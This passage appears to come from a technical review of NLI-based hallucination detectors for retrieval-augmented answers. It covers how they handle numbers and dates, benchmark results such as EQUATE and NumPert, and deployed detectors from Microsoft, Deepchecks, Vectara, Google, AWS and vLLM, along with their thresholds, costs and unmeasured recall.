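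A separate experiment shows why an encoder with a large window can still fail to use evidence in it. The team hid words that the encoder could recover only by looking back to an earlier part of the text. After ordinary training on long documents, accuracy dropped once the earlier part was more than 1,000 tokens away. The team then trained the encoder on words that appear in both halves of a document, hiding the later occurrence, and limited changes to the weights that mattered most to the original model. This extended the reliable range to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond 4,000 tokens, both versions performed poorly, although the window was eight times that length.

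This approach has the advantage of speed, as the detector processed a 24,000-token input in a single pass in 63 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues say that chunking often fails on real documents, but their long-document test compares the new model only with one that cuts the input. It remains unclear whether the same encoder would have done better with the full document or with a few well-chosen passages.

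## Tests with numbers, dates and quantities

A wrong figure can get past an NLI detector even when the context is a single sentence. Such errors are common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit in which experts confirmed 59 hallucination entries, 25 of them wrong numeric thresholds. People also miss these errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a new annotation of RAGTruth that added 3,540 unsupported passages to the original labels, 900 of them numeric or logical inconsistencies.

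### Five kinds of numeric claim

Checking a numeric claim can mean matching a figure, converting a unit or scale, allowing for rounding, comparing a figure with a bound, or calculating from several figures. The table gives an invented example of each, all using the premise "The film cost 12 million dollars to make and grossed 24.9 million dollars."

| Task | Hypothesis | Right label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
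| Matching | The film grossed 29.4 million dollars. | contradiction | The total cannot be both amounts. |
| Converting | The film cost $12,000,000. | entailment | The two forms give the same amount. |
| Rounding | The film grossed about 25 million dollars. | entailment | "About" easily covers a gap of 0.4%. |
| Bound | The film grossed more than 25 million dollars. | contradiction | 24.9 is less than 25. |
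| Calculating | The film grossed more than twice what it cost. | entailment | 24.9 / 12 = 2.075 |

The rounding and bound examples contain the same number but have opposite labels, so a model cannot choose the label just by judging how close two figures are. Some conversions need information that the context may lack. A distance in miles entails the same distance in kilometres, but a claim about the film's takings in euros is neutral unless the context gives an exchange rate. Dates can require any of these steps. For example, "before 2015" is a bound, and "three years later" requires a calculation.

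If the rounded claim leaves out "about", the right label depends on the annotation rules. *TabVer* (2024), which describes a system for checking claims against tables, reports that FEVEROUS annotators marked a claim as refuted if a number without a qualifier such as "about" did not match exactly. A reader following the looser PASCAL definition might accept "25 million". Even simple matching requires assumptions. If 79 people died in a crash, it is literally true that 78 did, so "78 people died" is a contradiction only if 78 means exactly 78 and both texts describe the same crash.

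### Why a wrong figure can look right

One explanation is word overlap. Changing "79" to "80" in "The crash took the lives of 79 people and injured some 170" leaves 11 of the 12 words the same, so a model that relies on shared words will give both versions nearly the same score.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* offers the clearest test of this idea, although it tests a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to label real-world claims as true or false given the evidence. After training on unaltered claims, the model accepted 96% of true claims and rejected 97% of false ones. But when the researchers changed the numbers in true claims to make them false, it rejected only 9% of them. It had evidently learned to recognise false claims by something other than their numbers. Training on altered claims as well raised that rate to 98%.

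Another explanation is tokenization. A model might receive 12345 as "123" and "45", which hides the place value of each digit. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists this among the causes of errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. In *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, Heil and Pramov (2025) tested a remedy on ModernBERT, an encoder they had trained as an NLI classifier for numeric claims. They split numbers from the right, so that 12345 becomes "12" and "345". Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, fell from 0.52 to 0.45 with short inputs and from 0.52 to 0.47 with long ones.

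This is weak evidence against the tokenization explanation. ModernBERT was pretrained on numbers split the usual way, and its scores on the training data fell too, which suggests that the new tokens were unfamiliar to it. Ni notes that changes of this kind often help only models trained with them from the start.

A lack of arithmetic in the training data could explain failures on calculated figures. *TabVer* tests a related question, whether calculation helps. Its system uses a language model to extract figures from a table and carry out operations such as addition, and it restricts the output to permitted operations and to numbers found in the table. Accuracy on numeric claims was 61.0% with neither calculations nor restrictions, 66.2% with calculations alone and 71.4% with both, so calculation accounts for about half of the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether more arithmetic in NLI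 training would have the same effect.

Finally, an answer may attach a correct figure to the wrong entity or year. In one RAGTruth case, the source said that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers in the answer appear in the source, so a model that only matches figures would miss the error. Despite the many available examples of this error, controlled tests of NLI detectors on it are hard to find.

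### EQUATE and the models of 2019

In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) assembled five test sets to find out whether NLI models could reason about quantities. They tested nine models trained on MultiNLI, along with Q-REAS, their own rule-based baseline, which extracts and compares quantities. The table gives accuracies in per cent. GPT, the best of the nine models on average, is OpenAI's 2018 language model fine-tuned as an NLI classifier.

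| Test set | Pairs | Source | Always the commonest label | GPT | Q-REAS |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | earlier entailment tests | 57.8 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
| NewsNLI | 968 | news and summaries | 50.7 | 72.2 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | 250 | economics headlines | 58.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Stress Test | 7,500 | algebra problems | 33.3 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | arithmetic problems | 50.0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |

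Across the five sets, the nine models scored an average of 0.7 points below a system that always guesses the most common label. Q-REAS beat GPT by an average of 24.2 points on the two sets made from mathematics problems, but trailed it by 8.1 points on the three sets of natural text, which depend more on wording.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is closer to what a hallucination detector does. They took entailed pairs from NewsNLI in which a quantity appeared in both texts and changed the quantity in the hypothesis, for example from 79 deaths to 80. GPT labelled 72.0% of the original pairs correctly, but only 51.2% of the 218 altered ones. Q-REAS's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 98.1%.

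GPT chose neutral in 42.7% of its errors on the altered pairs, so it labelled about 51% of the wrong figures contradictions, 21% neutral and 28% entailed. A detector using the most probable label would have caught 72% of the wrong figures if it flagged every answer not labelled entailed, but only 51% if it flagged only contradictions. The first rule would also have flagged 28% of the correct versions. NLI models have improved a great deal since 2019, so these rates don't describe current detectors, but the experiment would be easy to repeat.

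### NumPert and language models

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, ran a larger test, but only on large language models (LLMs), not NLI-style classifiers. They altered the numbers in true claims from QuanTemp, a collection of fact-checked numeric claims, so that the right verdict became "false". The table shows the range of accuracy across eight models, three of them tested both with and without a reasoning mode. The prompts contained no worked examples.

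| Alteration | Example | Altered claims rejected |
|---|---|---:|
| Different number, in words | 12 → fifteen | 56–86% |
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 dollars → about 1,200 dollars | 68–95% |
| Wrong range | 25 percent → between 30 and 40 percent | 75–93% |
| Random number of equal length | 100,000 → 423,823 | 79–97% |
| Negative number | 4% → −4% | 25–63% |
| Hidden number | 100,000 → hash marks | 11–26% |

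The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The largest drop came when Llama saw two worked examples in its prompt. It accepted 91.6% of the unaltered true claims but rejected only 8.9% of those with hidden numbers. (The paper's abstract gives 62% as the largest drop for leading proprietary systems, but its results include a fall of 74 points for GPT-4o mini.)

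These drops are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary wrong figures. A hidden number doesn't contradict the evidence, and the models often filled it in from the source. They also treated many minus signs as typing errors. The number-word test is more relevant, because it raised each figure by only 10% before writing it out in words.

Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made the models stricter. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B rejected 68% of hidden numbers, up from 16%. But it also accepted a correct range in place of an exact figure less often, and its accuracy on those claims fell from 62% to 44%.

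Aarnes and Setty also state that longer contexts generally reduce accuracy, but their evidence is correlational and mostly concerns the text that models generated while reasoning. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B produced about 876 reasoning tokens on average when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. Prompts were only 3% to 10% longer in the wrong cases. Difficult claims may simply lead to longer reasoning, and an NLI encoder doesn't generate reasoning text. Heil and Pramov did vary the amount of evidence given to an encoder, and ModernBERT scored 0.52 with either one or three pieces of evidence per question.

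Newer language models handle ordinary changes better. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74% of the altered claims, or about 90% excluding hidden and negative numbers. LLM judges can still miss small changes, though. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes one that caught 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker in answers about meetings, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers.

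Results on dates conflict. The same judge caught all 12 errors in the timing of events. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, GPT-5.2 found 83% of numerical errors but only 36% of temporal ones. LongNovel counts an error as found only if the model identifies it correctly, which is harder than rejecting the summary, and novels are much longer than meeting transcripts. EQUATE doesn't help resolve the conflict, because Ravichander and colleagues removed pairs that required only reasoning about time.

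### The missing tests of NLI detectors

A limited search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that changes figures in answers and then scores the altered answers with a DeBERTa NLI model, AlignScore, MiniCheck or Vectara's HHEM. Results on LLMs cannot substitute for such a study, because those models are far larger and are trained on different data. The edited summaries of Mujahid and colleagues cannot either, because all the edits were meant to preserve the meaning.

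The closest results compare whole datasets. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 50% on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, and 65% on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic, compared with 88% on CovidQA. It also scored only 53% on RAGTruth, which contains many other kinds of error, so the low scores on FinanceBench and DROP may not be due to a weakness with numbers.

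*TabVer* (2024) reports a similar comparison for a DeBERTa-v3 NLI model. On numeric claims about tables, the model's accuracy was 55.6%, while always guessing the most common label would score 64.8%. On all claims, the figures were 53.9% and 61.7%. The model trailed guessing by a similar margin on both sets and had seen only 64 training examples of the task, so these results are weak evidence about how it handles numbers in particular.

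HaluEval could supply a better test. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 of its hallucinated answers to questions that call for a number. Most gave a wrong number with as many digits as the correct one. Rewriting each hallucinated answer and its correct counterpart as full statements, then comparing a detector's p_E for the two, would show how much p_E responds to the figure alone.

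### What a threshold can and cannot do

Suppose a model is given the sentence about the film and assigns these invented p_E values: 0.97 to the correct total, 0.94 to the wrong total of 29.4 million and 0.80 to the correct rounding, "about 25 million". An entailment threshold above 0.94 catches the wrong total but also flags the correct rounding. Using p_C does not help, because a p_E of 0.94 leaves at most 0.06 for p_C. The difference score is then at least 0.88 and the ratio score at least 0.94, so the wrong total looks well supported under all four rules.

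If correct and wrong figures receive the same distribution of scores, every threshold flags the same share of both, and AUC is 0.5. Calibration cannot fix this because it changes the scores without separating the two groups. A conformal threshold that limits misses to 10% of wrong figures would also flag about 90% of correct ones.

A good overall AUC can hide poor detection of numeric errors. If a tenth of the errors are numeric, and a detector has an AUC of 0.5 on those and 0.9 on the rest, its overall AUC is still 0.86. An operator whose answers contain many numbers should therefore measure recall and false alarms on those answers separately.

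An entailment threshold is more useful when the model notices a wrong figure but labels it neutral, as GPT often did in EQUATE.

### Training on small changes to the evidence

Training on VitaminC's pairs of nearly identical premises addresses the problem in the model. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* tests the effect on numbers alone, again with Qwen3-8B. The test includes 5,227 pairs of evidence passages that differ only in a number. A model that ignored the evidence would never classify both correctly.

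| Extra training | VitaminC accuracy | Both versions right | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | – |
| QuanTemp, with altered claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model worse at noticing altered evidence. It accepted 24.9 million dollars as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". The researchers concluded that the model was checking whether the two figures were roughly equal and ignoring the words "more than". Training on VitaminC cut the share of pairs in which the model wrongly accepted a claim from 31.5% to 2.5%. Training on both datasets avoided the trade-off.

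It is therefore a good sign if an NLI detector was trained on VitaminC, but these percentages come from an eight-billion-parameter language model and may not hold for a DeBERTa encoder. The test pairs also resemble the training pairs and have one-sentence premises. The researchers caution that the model may still fail on unit conversions, date arithmetic and numbers in tables.

### A separate check on quantities

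The other approach is to check figures without the NLI model. The simplest check extracts every number from the answer and looks for it in the context. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, divide invented financial claims by how hard they are to detect. If the source contains no amounts of money, searching the answer for currency patterns is enough to catch "USD 1.3 billion". "Growth of 11%" requires a comparison with the source. A numeric check misses "maintained stable debt levels" because the phrase contains no number to extract.

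Searching for a number anywhere in the context also misses the "100 passengers" error, because the source does contain 100. Q-REAS records each quantity's value, unit and the thing it measures, along with details such as place and verb. It discards pairs with incompatible units, compares the rest and tries to derive any remaining figure by arithmetic. It predicts entailment only if it can justify every quantity in the hypothesis. This explains its 98.1% score on altered news pairs, but also its weakness on wording, such as treating "two people were injured in the attack" as support for "two people perpetrated the attack".

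A number check needs a tolerance for rounding, and no single tolerance suits every claim. Q-REAS allows 2% either way when a figure comes with a word such as "about". "About 25 million" covers 24.5 to 25.5 million, which includes the film's 24.9 million. But "about 20 people" covers only 19.6 to 20.4, so the check rejects it when the true figure is 21, though most readers would accept it. Without "about", the check rejects even 25 million for the film. A wider tolerance would fix these cases but let through more wrong figures, including wrong clinical thresholds, where a small difference matters.

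Derived figures, such as totals, are harder still to check. A check that only looks for matching numbers will flag a correct total that the context never states. A check that calculates has to choose the right operation. In *TabVer*'s analysis of 160 claims, the system chose correctly for all the sums but for only 46% of counts, 25% of comparisons and 17% of differences, though some of these groups were probably small. Trying every operation risks accepting a wrong figure because it happens to equal one of the results. With ten figures there are 45 pairs, and adding, subtracting and multiplying each pair, and dividing it both ways, gives up to 225 results. Checking units removes many of these chance matches but not all.

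*INVAR-Agri* (2026) found that adding a rule-based check to a trained language model caught more errors in translated farm machinery manuals but raised more false alarms. The model alone detected 90% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 13% of edits that preserved the meaning. With the rules added, these rates rose to 97% and 39%. Alerts on unmodified text rose only from 3% to 4%, so most of the added false alarms came from rewording. Answers from a language model usually reword their source, so an operator who adds a numeric check to an NLI detector could send mismatches to a reviewer, with the figures from the source and the answer side by side, instead of rejecting the answer automatically.

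## Reports from systems in use

Customer-service bots write many sentences that need no support, such as "we can look into that for you". No help article entails such a sentence, so a detector that checks every sentence is likely to flag it. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, built a detector for this setting and tested it on conversations from a bank, a credit union, a broadband provider and a maker of cryptocurrency software. All four companies already used GPT-3.5 to suggest replies based on retrieved help articles.

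The team took about 50 past conversations from each company and had four open models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, write replies to them. Three annotators labelled 1,575 sentences. Just over half (810) contained nothing to check, and 473 of the other 765 (62%) were unsupported. This percentage is not the error rate customers experienced, because models the companies did not use wrote many of the labelled replies.

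### Filtering out small talk

The RAGHalu system runs two DeBERTa classifiers in sequence. The first removes sentences that could not be true or false. The second compares the rest with the retrieved articles and labels them supported or unsupported, without distinguishing claims that contradict the articles from claims that add to them. In one invented example, a customer asks for a car loan, but the retrieved article gives a 5.5% rate for mortgages only. The first classifier should remove "Sure I can help with that", and the second should reject the claim that car loans start at 5.5%.

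A single three-label classifier often confused small talk with unsupported claims. Its F1 for unsupported sentences was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the two classifiers together and 0.60 for a GPT-3.5 prompt with the same three labels. The next table leaves out small talk and averages the F1 for unsupported sentences over the four companies. Its last row is a calculation from the label counts.

| Detector | F1 |
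|---|---:|
| RAGHalu, second classifier | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the same data | 0.91 |
| Google's T5 NLI model, 11 billion parameters | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 with a two-label prompt | 0.83 |
| Vectara's open model | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 0.74 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.75 |

The ordinary NLI model did no better than flagging everything, even though the team counted "neutral" as unsupported. RAGHalu and Mistral had the advantage of training on other sentences from the same companies. But a similar DeBERTa model trained on three companies and tested on the fourth still had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97. The test data had only about 150 checkable sentences, so small differences in the table mean little.

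RAGHalu sends opinions to its second classifier, which can flag them, because the team did not want a company's bot to bias customers. The annotators in Steen and colleagues' dialogue data treated opinions less strictly. *HalluciNot* (2025) adds a category for common knowledge, which an answer may state correctly even if the context does not mention it.

Many of RAGHalu's errors came from poor retrieval. The worse the retrieved article matched the customer's question, the more often the detector was wrong (correlation −0.95). Zimmerman and colleagues warn that if none of the articles fit, the system will flag nearly every statement. A rise in flags can therefore mean that the search, rather than the language model, has got worse.

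Later studies with labelled customer conversations are hard to find. In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong instead used credit policies and sustainability reports from banking, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa also did best there.

### Retrieval for a 512-token model

Deepchecks sells software for evaluating language-model applications. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes its detector, which uses retrieval to fit long contexts into an NLI model with a 512-token window. The detector splits the answer into claims of up to 60 tokens, and a small classifier removes greetings, titles and other non-factual text. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant chunks of the context, and the number of chunks depends on the space the claim leaves in the window. The NLI model returns p_E for each claim, and a final formula combines these scores, giving extra weight to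 low ones as a compromise between the mean and the minimum.

Deepchecks reports an F1 of 0.83 for its detector on the RAGTruth benchmark, not on live traffic. It also tested the detector on private data closer to its customers' use but gives no figures. The same design scored 0.72 with public NLI and retrieval models. The higher score depends on Deepchecks' proprietary NLI model and other improvements to chunking and retrieval.

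| RAGTruth task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question answering | 88.4% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| News summaries | 85.4% | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Text written from structured data | 64.4% | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The detector may be no better than random on the last task. GPT-4-turbo had 64.3% precision and 100% recall there, and flagging every answer would give the same result if 64.3% of them contained errors. Gerner and colleagues blame the difficulty of chunking formatted data and a lack of similar training examples.

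The averaging method also makes Deepchecks' overall figure look better against those of rival detectors. Its precision and recall are plain averages over the three tasks, whereas the rivals' figures give more weight to tasks with more errors. Most of the errors are in the structured-data task, where Deepchecks did worst. Weighted the same way as the rivals', its F1 would be about 0.78, slightly below the 0.79 of LettuceDetect, a detector that, unlike Deepchecks' model, was trained on RAGTruth.

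### Microsoft's three detectors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe a system that Microsoft ran on live traffic. They began by reading 500 outputs, mostly summaries, and found hallucinations in 34. New names or other entities accounted for only 5% of the errors they could check against the source, so a search for unfamiliar names would have missed most of those errors.

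The service combines three detectors. The first identifies entities and checks whether the source supports them. The second is a DeBERTa NLI model trained on standard NLI data, examples with document-length premises, and examples labelled by GPT-4. The third, also built on DeBERTa, marks individual words as unsupported. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, combine the three outputs into one score. The team trained the trees on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4.

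| Detector, on 1,400 internal summaries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entities | 49.6% | 39.7% |
| NLI | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Marked words | 61.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 66.2% |

The word-marking model did as well as GPT-4, which had labelled its training data. Wang and colleagues give no result for the boosted trees on this test, so it is unclear how much the combination added.

In a separate check on 630 bullet points from summaries, the service flagged 25, and a human reviewer agreed with 15 of the flags (60%). GPT-4 then rewrote the flagged text and fixed 10 of the 15 real errors. On live traffic, precision was above 80% with GPT-4 as the judge. The trees were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, which explains some of that agreement.

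Over one month, the service flagged 3.2% of outputs. If only 60% of those flags were right, the version that blocked every flagged output would have withheld correct text from users in about 1.3% of all outputs. Adding a rewriting step cut the share of outputs blocked to 0.58%. The team had set the threshold for high precision and few blocks, since blocking too much would make the product unavailable to its users. They also found that the right balance of quality, speed and cost differed between applications.

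### What the products' thresholds mean

The next table compares five products, as described in Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*. vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that routes requests to language models, and its detector is called HaluGate.

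| Product | Output | Threshold | Separates contradictions from additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara HHEM | probability that a summary has no hallucination | 0.5 suggested | no |
| Google check grounding | roughly the share of claims with support | 0.6 by default, for citations | no |
| Amazon Bedrock | score for support by the source | customer must choose; 0.7 suggested for some uses | no |
| Azure groundedness detection | yes or no, with the unsupported text | none described | no |
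| HaluGate | unsupported words, with optional NLI labels | 0.8 for words, 0.9 for NLI | yes |

The same score means different things in different products. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is invented, Google's score should be near 0.9 because nine sentences have support, while Vectara's should be near 0 because the answer contains a hallucination. Google's 0.6 threshold sets how strong the evidence must be before the service cites a source for a claim, and is not a cutoff for flagging answers. In Google's example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54 because the second sentence gets no credit for being partly correct.

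Amazon Bedrock blocks answers that score below the threshold, or only reports them if the customer prefers. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the threshold as a required setting, so there is no default. Bedrock has two versions of the check. Classic, the default, lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while Standard allows both. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversation and reasoning in Standard. It advises customers who switch versions to test their thresholds again, because the two versions can score the same answer differently.

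When Microsoft launched Azure's detector, it described a language model fine-tuned to judge claims as entailed, refuted or neutral. The detector can therefore probably tell contradictions from unsupported additions, but the service reports only whether text is ungrounded, which text, and what proportion of the whole it makes up. Google Cloud's technical reference mentions "anti-citations", presumably evidence against a claim, but the fields it describes for each claim include only supporting citations.

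HaluGate reports whether an unsupported passage contradicts the context or only adds to it. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* described the system in December 2025. A first model filters out requests that need no fact-checking, such as requests for poems. A second marks unsupported words in the answer, and an NLI model then compares each marked passage with the context. Contradictions get a severity of 4 and additions a severity of 2, and the system drops the flag if the context entails the passage. An operator can therefore block answers that contain contradictions and only attach a warning to those that contain additions.

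The word-marking model's F1 for hallucinated text is 59%. The NLI model can remove false alarms but cannot recover hallucinations that the word-marking model missed, and vLLM reports no accuracy for the two models combined. The hypotheses are also short fragments, such as "built in 1950", which raises the same problem as checking "1998" without its question.

### Speed and cost

Faujdar and Kadvani's 184-million-parameter model processed 3.9 answers a second on a laptop processor, which is fast enough to check one short answer while a user waits. Embedding similarity was about 15 times as fast, at 58 answers a second.

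HaluGate's models are of similar size but run in software optimised for speed. vLLM reports that the complete check takes a median of 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and 162 milliseconds in slow cases. The word-marking step alone takes about 125 milliseconds for a 4,000-token context and 365 for a 16,000-token one. vLLM estimates that a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs $0.01 to $0.03 per request.

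Cheaper LLM judges narrow the cost gap. In 2024, Zimmerman and colleagues put the cost of checking one sentence at $0.00037 with GPT-3.5 and $0.000077 with RAGHalu. At that price, GPT-3.5 would cost about $0.0011 for a reply with three factual sentences, roughly a tenth of vLLM's lowest estimate. GPT-3.5 was slightly faster, at 295 milliseconds compared with 391 for RAGHalu. The team estimated that RAGHalu would save a telecom company with ten million replies a month about $105,000 a year.

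The saving depends on heavy use, because a rented graphics card costs the same when it is idle. The team's card cost $172 a month for eight hours a day. GPT-3.5 would have been cheaper for fewer than about 465,000 sentences a month.

### Sending only the hard cases to a judge

A cascade combines the two. The NLI model passes answers with a high p_E, flags those with a very low one, and sends the middle band to an LLM judge instead of a human reviewer. If the judge sees a share ρ of the claims, the average cost per claim is

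cost of the NLI model + ρ × cost of the judge

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the two models divide them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| NLI verdict | Claims | Unsupported | What happens next |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pass | 800 | 12 | accepted without a judge |
| Uncertain | 180 | 20 | judge catches 18 and wrongly flags 8 others |
| Flag | 20 | 18 | flagged without a judge |

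The cascade catches 36 of the 50 unsupported claims, with 10 false alarms. It costs 39% as much as sending every claim to the judge at Zimmerman and colleagues' prices, and would cost 19% as much with a judge at $0.01 per claim. Even a perfect judge could not raise recall above 76%, because 12 of the unsupported claims never reach it. An operator can reduce the number of claims missed this way by accepting fewer claims automatically, but this requires more calls to the judge.

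In Microsoft's cascade, small models accept 96.8% of outputs and send only those they flag to GPT-4, so GPT-4 cannot correct the hallucinations they miss. One of the two rewriting prompts that the team tested tells GPT-4 to leave the text alone if it finds no hallucination, so text flagged by mistake can stay unchanged. Most users do not notice the GPT-4 step, since the median delay is about one second, but for the slowest 2% the delay is at least 7.1 seconds.

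### Errors that nobody counts

Operators usually review only the answers that a detector flags, which measures precision but not recall. In Microsoft's check, the reviewer judged the 25 flagged bullet points and confirmed errors in 15, a precision of 60%. Wang and colleagues report no review of the other 605, so recall is unknown. If 1% of those contained errors, the service caught 15 of about 21 (71%), but if 5% did, it caught 15 of about 45 (33%).

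Monitoring the traffic with a stronger model helps only if that model finds the errors. On Microsoft's internal summaries, GPT-4 missed about a third of the hallucinations that annotators had marked. Wang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, and found that the annotators had overlooked ten hallucinations and GPT-4 five.

Nearly all these figures also come from the people who built the systems. In one outside test, Shelf measured a precision of 73% and a recall of 35% for Azure's detector on answers swapped between questions, which should be among the easiest errors to spot. Shelf sells knowledge-management software, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Some swapped answers may also have still agreed with the source.

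An operator can estimate how many errors the detector misses by having people check a random sample of unflagged answers. If 300 such answers contain no errors, the true error rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). A system that passes a million answers a month could still miss almost 10,000 errors in that month.
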